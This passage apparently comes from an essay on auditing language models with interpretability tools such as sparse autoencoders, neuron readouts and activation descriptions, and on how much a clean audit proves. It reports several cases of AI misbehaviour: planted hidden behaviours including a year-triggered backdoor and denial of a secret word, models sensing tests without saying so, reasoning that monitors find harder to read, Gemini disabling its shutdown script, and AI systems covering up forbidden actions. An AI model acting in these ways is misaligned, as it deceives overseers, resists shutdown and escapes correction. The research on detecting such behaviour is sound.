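The search becomes much easier if the auditor also has a copy of the model from before the training that caused the problem. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. They ranked the SAE's latents by how much their activation had increased after this training. One latent near the top responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Steering an ordinary model towards this latent made it misbehave, and steering the altered models away from it improved their behaviour.

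Shone and Dunlap made the same kind of comparison with neurons, then tested whether it helped an auditor. They used 68 fine-tuned models, 58 with a hidden behaviour and 10 without. Some of the 58 stated a planted falsehood or made assumptions about the user's gender. Others gave hints about a secret word but denied it when someone guessed correctly. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, was not told how any of the models had been trained. It examined each of the 58 models three times with each set of tools, for a total of 174 audits per set.

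| Tools available to the auditor | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, and steering along the main direction of the fine-tuning change | 61% |
| Both of these, and neuron readouts | 75% |

Of the 35-percentage-point rise from 40% to 75% that 新智元 emphasises, 21 points came from steering along the direction in which fine-tuning had changed the model most, which doesn't require interpreting any neurons. The neurons added the other 14 points, still a useful gain over a strong baseline.

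An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can miss behaviour that the prompts don't trigger. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only when the year was 2027. The auditor's prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but with neuron readouts the auditor still identified it in all three attempts. This probably worked because fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons whose roles were fixed in the original training, so a neuron that already had a recognisable meaning changed its activity in a way that helped reveal the behaviour.

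These conditions favour the auditor. Each flaw came from a small, separate piece of training, and the auditor could compare the result with a version that lacked it. If a bad tendency develops gradually during a model's main training, there may be no clean version to compare. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the audits using a description of what each model had learned, which is possible only when somebody already knows the answer. The percentages cover only flawed models, and a developer would also need to know how often the same auditor reports a flaw in a model that has none.

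### What internal evidence has shown before release

Companies have started to use such evidence in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that they publish with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic used transcripts of its own alignment tests to compare SAE latents from earlier and later in training. The latents that had grown most included one for fake or suspicious content, which supported the suspicion that the model had learned to recognise tests. The latents helped identify what to investigate, though the steering experiment that followed did not require them.

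Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined it with natural language autoencoders, which describe activation vectors in words. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but did not say so, and the researchers corroborated their findings with independent methods. This helped the audit, but it is not a success for separated features, because each description covers a whole activation vector rather than individual features.

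Internal methods may become more useful as models do more reasoning without writing it out. Anthropic's latest system card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way (cited in Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has similarly reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading a model's written reasoning was the simple method that explained why Gemini had disabled its shutdown script. If less of the reasoning appears in words, this baseline will get worse, and a probe or dictionary could become the best available method without having improved.

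Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities partly for this reason. It used to concentrate on breaking models completely into understandable components, but now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of this work aims to catch misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. The team also investigates incidents, such as those in which AI systems attacked real people's computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier, so two of the groups that did most to develop sparse dictionaries no longer treat a full decomposition as their main route to safety.

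### Can a search rule anything out?

If auditors find a deceptive mechanism, developers have something to correct, but if they find none, the model may be safe or they may have missed one. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list of features because it would remove this doubt, but no method has come close to providing one. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The list would be about 3% complete by those figures, but nobody knows the true total, and it may not be well defined if larger dictionaries keep dividing the same concepts more finely.

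A short calculation shows how much coverage matters. Let $p$ be the probability, before the audit, that a model has some dangerous mechanism. Let $c$ be the share of such mechanisms that the method can represent, and $d$ the chance that an auditor recognises one that it does represent. If the audit finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism is there becomes

$$\frac{p\,(1 - cd)}{1 - p\,cd}$$

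With $p = 10\%$ and $d = 90\%$, the results are as follows.

| Coverage $c$ | Probability of danger after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 3% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 2.1% |
| 100% | 1.1% |

At 3% coverage, a clean result gives almost no reassurance. Coverage of the features that matter in everyday use is probably much higher, because dictionaries find common features first. But safety researchers worry most about mechanisms that become active only in rare situations, which a dictionary is most likely to miss. The last row doesn't reach zero because, even with better coverage, an auditor may fail to recognise a feature that is on the list.

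One reply is that researchers can measure the miss rate without knowing how many features there are. They can plant flaws in many models and count how often auditors find them, as Shone and Dunlap did. This avoids the argument about what counts as a feature, but it takes a great many models to support a strong claim. Even if the auditor had found the hidden behaviour in all 58 models, the true miss rate could still be 5%, because an auditor with that rate would find all 58 about one time in 20 ($0.95^{58} \approx 0.05$). The estimate would also apply only to flaws that resemble the planted ones.

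Using several methods helps if they fail for different reasons. If two independent methods each miss a quarter of all flaws, only about 6% of flaws will escape both. Running the same method twice gives much less protection, because it will tend to miss the same flaws. A probe, a dictionary and a search of the training data are more likely to have different weaknesses, so a dictionary could be worth adding to an audit even if it does worse than the others by itself. Researchers seldom measure how much a method adds to others. The comparison on the 113 datasets measured this for SAEs, but for ordinary classification and not for finding hidden aims.

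### Do labelled features predict what a model will do?

A complete list of a model's features would not show whether the model is safe. Even a harmless model has features for deception, so auditors need to know when those features influence what the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour from its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. Labelled features do not yet make this possible. For example, Tigges and colleagues' neuron descriptions can be used to predict whether a neuron will fire on a passage, but not whether the model will lie to a user.

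Knowing which features are active is far from knowing what the network will do. Suppose an auditor sees that features for loyalty to the user and for keeping a secret are both active. The auditor can't tell from the labels which will have more effect on the output. That depends on how strong each one is, which later parts of the network use them, and what else is active. For example, the six subcomponents that produced "her" after "The princess lost" stopped doing so once certain others became active.

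A safety case requires predictions about how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations where nobody intervenes. Defenders can point to successful predictions, such as those about swapping Texas for California and ablating the refusal direction, but these concern what happens after researchers change the activations on a known kind of prompt.

The other reply is that many uses don't require general predictions. Sharkey and colleagues also count a network as understood if people can use its mechanisms for practical goals, such as controlling it more precisely. Amodei's comparison with medical scans fits this view. A doctor can find a tumour with a scan, treat it and check the result without being able to predict what the patient will do next.

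This is a good argument for using features to find and correct particular faults, as in the small example of the gender classifier, but a less convincing one for using them as assurance that a system is safe. Doctors know roughly how often a scan misses a tumour because they have followed many patients, and there is no such record for AI systems with hidden aims. Researchers could start to build one by predicting from a model's internals how it will act in new situations. They should compare those predictions with the guesses of someone who has read only the model's earlier answers.
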